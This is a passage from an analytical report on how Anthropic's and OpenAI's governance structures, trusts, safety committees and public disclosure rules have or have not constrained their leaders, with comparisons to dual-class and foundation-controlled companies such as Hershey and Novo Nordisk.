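But OpenAI has not said which models these were, how long the delays lasted or whether managers objected. Managers may have readily agreed to wait a week for more tests, or the committee may have held back a major product for a month against Altman's wishes. Kolter's testimony is consistent with both. The committee would have done useful work in the first case, but only in the second would it have overruled anyone, as the structure's designers intended. A request is also weaker than an order to halt a release, which the committee has the power to give.

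### What companies without mission guardians do

Google's founders hold most of the votes in its parent company through a dual-class share structure. Google has no equivalent of Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025.

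Google gave up a military contract without a trust overseeing it, and later withdrew a promise much as Anthropic did. This makes it harder to credit Anthropic's structure with the Pentagon refusal, which might have happened anyway under leaders with the same views or under enough pressure from staff. It also suggests that mission guardians did not make Anthropic's safety promise any more durable than Google's. However, Google is only one company, and the two promises covered different things.

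Rival leaders have also endorsed caution in words, which is easy until one company has to slow down first. When Amodei called in September for companies to slow the development of their strongest models, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Altman agreed within hours, 虎嗅网 reports.

Older companies offer some evidence that guardians can help a company keep to its mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research on firms owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe. These firms have been fairly profitable, and some scholars think they are better at keeping to a mission. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors are separate from the firm's managers and think of themselves as its owners. OpenAI has little of this separation because its two boards overlap so much. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but according to the chapter they are unlikely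 to come to feel like owners, because they serve one-year terms and turnover is high.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of a "reckless attempt to amass power". The signers, who disagree about much else, include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, who coined the term "amoral drift" with Zingales, also signed.

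Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organizers' three charges:

- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its safety policy in February by dropping its promise to pause alone.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Amodei had answered much of this in his October reply to Calvin. He defended the policy change but conceded that Anthropic could have handled several other matters better, including a draft bill it had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In his November essay, he answers the charge of racing with the "race to the top" argument, while admitting that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission.

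*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds this record mixed, with Anthropic sometimes making sacrifices for safety and sometimes not. That seems fair. The first charge describes a real tension, which Amodei concedes. The second accurately describes what Anthropic did, and Amodei's answer gives a reason for it. Neither charge settles whether a different company in Anthropic's place would have been more dangerous.

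Anthropic's public lobbying position has changed. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Calvin's criticism of the leaked draft may have contributed to this change, though Amodei had opposed an earlier attempt to block state laws in 2025. If so, criticism from an outsider with no vote had a more visible effect on Anthropic than any known action by its trustees.

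The statement does not mention the trust or the founders' votes. Its signers judge Anthropic by its conduct, and if they are right, the trustees have either approved of that conduct or been unable to change it.

### Which cases pass

| Case | Known or likely cost | Who seems to have decided | Do the overseers pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | $200 million contract and a threatened blacklisting | Amodei | No; it shows his values |
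| Anthropic limits the release of Mythos | Delayed sales | Anthropic's leaders, perhaps with the trustees | Cannot tell |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | None to the company | The board, after consulting the trustees | No |
| Anthropic delays training | At least six weeks; over 100 staff moved | "We", in Amodei's words | Cannot tell |
| OpenAI drops "safely" | None | The nonprofit | No, though little may depend on it |
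| OpenAI pauses training | Up to about two weeks each time | Apparently managers, after incidents in July and September | Cannot tell |
| OpenAI's safety committee requests two delays | Unknown | The committee | Possibly |

The clearest success came from outside both companies. After OpenAI's leaders proposed ending its nonprofit's control, the attorneys general helped to preserve that control in 2025. The structures failed most clearly in 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and had to reinstate him within days.

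The overseers who may have changed what leaders did were those who could object to a particular act. The attorneys general could challenge OpenAI's restructuring in court, and OpenAI's safety committee could delay the release of a particular model. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable veto, and replacing directors is so drastic that they may never do it over a single model. Any other influence they have comes through private conversations. Anthropic could make the trust much easier to judge by publishing one case in which the trustees objected to a plan and the leaders changed it.

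## Whether outside shareholders and public disclosure would do better

Some critics of controlled ownership want more public disclosure, and others want outside shareholders to have more votes. Anthropic's listing greatly increased disclosure but left outside shareholders unable to win a vote, so it is a fairly good test of what disclosure can do by itself.

### What outsiders could not find out

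When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it published a description but kept the trust agreement private. The AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman got Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and analyzed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Changing the trust's rights in the charter required the approval of at least 75% of the directors and a large shareholder vote. That requirement would protect the trust well once the trust elected most of the board. But Stein-Perlman expected that most of the shareholders' power over the trust came from the trust agreement, which he couldn't read.

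The charter also left it unclear when the trust would control the board. The trust would gain its majority in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. One reader of the post noticed that Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024 and guessed that the trust already had its majority. Outsiders could not check this, because the board could make that determination in private.

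Because the trust agreement was secret, some of its terms may have looked worse than they were. The trust's designers wrote that certain groups of shareholders could "enforce" the trust, and Stein-Perlman feared this would let investors control it. Someone independent later told him that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He was relieved but could not verify this. He asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let an outsider read it and report any serious concerns.

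Two years later loops was still asking for the same document, and for a "Voting Agreement" that the charter mentioned. The trust appeared to be a party to that agreement, which could have bound the trustees to choose directors in a particular way. An earlier charter had also required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders. Another private agreement listed those decisions, so outsiders didn't know what they were. On a five-member board, three directors chosen by the trust would have made up only 60%, too few to approve those decisions on their own.

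Bilanz reported on 22 October 2026 that Anthropic's executives had stressed fast-growing revenue at a recent meeting with stock market investors, while the trust's rules remained undisclosed.

### What the October filing revealed

Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement of 26 October. Rijo lists 33 exhibits to the statement, and the last two are the trust and founder agreements.

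| | Before 26 October 2026 | After the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement | Private; the designers had published a summary | Public |
| Voting agreement | Private; known from references in the charter | None listed under that name; a stockholders' agreement is public |
| Power to overrule the trust | Investors, reportedly with 85% of the votes | Founders and employees together |
| Finances | Press reports and figures the company chose to release | Audited accounts and long-term commitments |
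| Large stakes | Press reports, such as about 2% for Dario Amodei | About 240 million shares per founder; 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google |
| Contracts with suppliers | Private | Public, with some prices and targets blacked out |
| Safety decisions | What Anthropic chose to publish or AI laws required | Much the same |

The voting agreement may have ended with the listing, as such agreements between private shareholders usually do. If so, the public may never learn whether it had limited the trustees' choice of directors.

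The rest of the filing settled many questions and replaced rumors with numbers that people could debate. It showed, for example, that Amodei's stake was closer to 1.3% than 2%, though new shares may have diluted it since the first reports. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) highlighted the losses in its headline, but Mowshowitz explained that a loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes as Anthropic's share price rose. The company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same half-year.

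Published figures for Anthropic's spending commitments cover different things and come from different dates. Hoffman and colleagues reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, Mowshowitz put all computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Zinner used the final prospectus to put total commitments at about $900 billion. Zinner's figure of $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September may matter most for a decision to delay a model, because Anthropic has to pay that amount soon whether or not it has a new model to sell.

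Disclosure also gave Anthropic's critics better evidence. For example, the company's statements to investors about self-improving AI support one of the charges behind the MisAnthropic Statement.

None of this seems to have hurt the mission. The trust and the founders kept their special shares, and investors paid about $81 billion for stock after they could read the terms. That makes it hard to justify keeping the trust agreement private for three years. The rules for replacing a trustee would be of very little use to a rival, unlike Anthropic's chip prices, which a rival could use to bargain with the same suppliers.

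Anthropic could still withhold information that it treats as confidential and that is not material to investors. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. The missing targets matter for safety as well as money, because without them outsiders can't tell how long a delay could last before it put Google's remaining $10 billion at risk.

### What a listing does not require

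As a controlled company, Anthropic does not need independent directors to set executives' pay or choose board candidates, though it still needs an independent audit committee. KSL attributes this status to the trust's power over the board. Oddly, because an independent trust controls the board, Anthropic may put its own president on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance.

The SEC can require a company to disclose its governance structure more clearly, but it does not judge whether the structure is wise and does not normally forbid a bad one. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy.

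Listing brings no general duty to publish safety decisions either, so a dispute between the trustees and the chief executive over delaying a model could stay private. But a listed company normally has four business days to report that a director has joined or left, and if a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's policies, it must describe the disagreement. So if a director chosen by the trust quit over a dangerous release, the public should learn why within a week. A listed company must also report any arrangement behind a new director's selection, so outsiders would not have had to guess who chose Chris Liddell. Trustees are not directors, however, so a trustee who resigned in protest would not trigger the same report, and a dispute that ended in a compromise would probably stay private.

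Anthropic's filing is also written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Mowshowitz thinks it makes Anthropic sound as normal as possible, playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The filing mentions existential risk only briefly. A company trying to sell $81 billion of stock has a reason to write that way, though it could be sued for hiding the risks.

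Laws about AI are better suited than disclosure rules for listed companies to making developers disclose safety information. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers, whether private or listed, to publish their safety frameworks and to report on new models when they release them.

Anthropic has also promised to report to the public every year, while Delaware only requires a PBC to report to its shareholders every two years. The first of these annual reports is Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and gives examples, including the more than 33,000 serious software flaws that defenders found with Claude. The report ends with about two pages of commentary by the trustees.

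Someone could check a claim like that, but Anthropic chose the measures itself, and experts told ABC News that its rules give it wide leeway to do so. A count of software flaws doesn't help anyone judge whether the company took too great a risk in building the model that found them.

### What is known about OpenAI

For a private company, OpenAI has had to reveal a lot about who controls it. The attorneys general published their terms in October 2025, a year before Anthropic filed its trust agreement. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI's nonprofit must also file public tax documents every year, which Anthropic does not have to do. Outsiders can use those documents to follow changes in the nonprofit's mission statement. Anthropic's mission has changed too, from "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to humanity's long-term benefit,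 but finding this out required ordering its charters from Delaware.

OpenAI discloses much less about its business. It has not published full audited accounts, a current list of its large shareholders or the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right. Much of what the public knows about its directors' conduct came from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. A lawsuit can reveal facts that a company would not volunteer, but only those relevant to the dispute, and often years after the events.

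A stock market listing would fill many of these gaps in disclosure. It could also weaken the safeguards if OpenAI first persuaded the attorneys general to relax their terms. Fried, who raised this possibility, told Fortune that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". If the terms were relaxed, the public would get OpenAI's accounts, but the Foundation would lose some of its control. The attorneys general could avoid this by requiring the business to publish the missing contracts and accounts while it is still private.

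### How companies with unequal votes perform

The case for giving outside shareholders more votes rests mostly on how dual-class companies fare over time. These companies have become common. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's data showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Large investors object to these structures but keep buying the shares.

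The strong returns that Ritter found for dual-class technology companies cover only the first three years after listing. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, followed American dual-class companies for longer and compared them with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies started out with higher market values relative to the book value of their assets, but this advantage faded and became a discount roughly six to nine years after listing. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019), by Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely, also found that older dual-class companies fell behind in profit margins, innovation and productivity.

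These results fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument that founder control gets worse over time. They also explain how Ritter's numbers and the investors' complaints can both be right. If Anthropic followed the average pattern, its founders' control would begin to cost shareholders money between about 2032 and 2035. But Anthropic may do better than average, because the trust's directors can replace a failing founder.

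Some evidence suggests that expiry dates on founder control help. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, presented a comparison of 157 dual-class companies that had listed over about 15 years. Soon after listing, companies with permanent founder control and those with an expiry date had similar valuations. Seven or more years after listing, those with permanent control were worth much less relative to their assets. But founders who accept an expiry date may differ from those who refuse one, for instance by being more confident that shareholders will want to keep them, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap an expiry date would close.

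The larger problem is that all these researchers measured results for investors. If the three-month delay that costs Anthropic's shareholders $70 billion prevented a disaster that would have fallen on other people, the company would have done exactly what its founders promised, but by these measures it would count as badly run. Studies of share prices can show what unequal votes may cost investors, but not whether those votes protect a mission.

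### Hershey, Novo Nordisk and other foundation-controlled companies

Companies controlled by foundations or trusts look like a closer match to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the best-known study of such a company is about Hershey. In July 2002, the trust that controls the chocolate company for the benefit of a school announced that it might sell the company. Hershey's shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it could hurt the town of Hershey, and won a temporary court order against it. The trust abandoned the sale, and the shares fell to $65.

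In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that, after allowing for the wider market, the announcement raised the share price by over 25% and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion in total, including roughly $850 million for the trust itself.

This gives critics of controlled ownership strong evidence, because investors evidently thought the company would be worth far more without the trust in charge. It is also relevant to OpenAI, whose safeguards depend on attorneys general. Pennsylvania's attorney general acted quickly and effectively, but did so for the town's voters rather than the schoolchildren the trust exists to serve.

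Hershey is still a poor guide to what OpenAI's or Anthropic's overseers would do, as Fried and Reiter explain. The Hershey Trust needs money for its school, so a more profitable chocolate company helps its mission. The same is broadly true of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, whose controlling foundation spends its income on research and other good causes. Neither regularly has to choose between its purpose and its investors' profits. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia are no better as examples because, according to Fried and Reiter, they lack investors who could lose money from such a choice.

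Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can use its votes. Its foundation owns a little over a quarter of the shares but has about three-quarters of the votes. In October 2025, after the share price had fallen steeply, the chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave because they disagreed with the foundation about how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chair then became the company's chair. Anthropic's trustees have a similar power over four directors. But Novo Nordisk's foundation was trying to make a struggling business more competitive, and nobody has yet seen a foundation replace a board because a successful company was growing too dangerously.

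The change also went against research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, who found that Danish foundation-owned companies performed better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from the managers. A separate board may also defend a mission better, since it has less reason to excuse its own decisions, but their data can't confirm that because they were again measuring business results.

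### Would outside shareholders ask for more safety?

Investors who own a little of everything would not necessarily push an AI company to take more risk, though outside shareholders are usually assumed to do so. Suppose that releasing a model early would add $70 billion to Anthropic's value but carry a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage to other companies, for example through a cyberattack on banks and power grids. The expected damage is $100 billion, which is more than Anthropic would gain.

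| Owner | Gain on Anthropic shares | Expected loss on other shares | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund with 5% of Anthropic and 5% of the other companies | $3.5 billion | $5 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |
| Technology fund with 1% of Anthropic and none of the others | $0.7 billion | None | Gains $0.7 billion |
| Anthropic's founders, with 9.3% and none of the others | $6.5 billion | None | Gain $6.5 billion |

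The numbers are invented, but real owners differ in the same way. If they consider only money, the index fund should oppose the release and the founders should support it. This is the best argument for giving outside shareholders more say over safety, and defenders of controlled ownership rarely address it.

This argument assumes the index fund would know about the 1% risk, but a listed company need not publish the tests that would reveal it. Fund managers compete largely on low fees, so they have little reason to pay experts to study one company's models. They also count only damage to their investments, which leaves out most of what people fear from AI, including deaths. And if a rival would release a similar model anyway, blocking Anthropic's might not reduce the fund's losses.

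The evidence from investors' past behavior is mixed. In 2023 Microsoft and Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return before the board had properly explained why it dismissed him. ABC News reports that shareholders generally don't like public benefit corporations (PBCs), because boards gain power at shareholders' expense. Yet the software company Veeva Systems needed shareholder approval to become a PBC in 2021, and got it. Veeva is much smaller than Anthropic, though, and nobody was asking its shareholders to give up tens of billions of dollars.

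Shareholders have also voted on proposals about AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American labor federation, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and to disclose their ethical guidelines for it. The proposals failed, with about 37.5% of the vote at Apple and about 43% at Netflix, but that is high support for proposals that management opposes. The federation's main concern was workers' rights rather than catastrophic risks, and a report costs a company very little. The votes therefore suggest that many investors want more information about AI, but they are weak evidence that the same investors would vote to delay a profitable model.

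Anthropic's founders have about 61% of the general vote. If they opposed a proposal for more safety reporting, it would get only about 31% of the total vote even with 80% of the other votes. Investors and the trustees could still exclude the founders' votes to see how much support the proposal had among other shareholders, and the trustees could consider that when deciding whether to replace a director.
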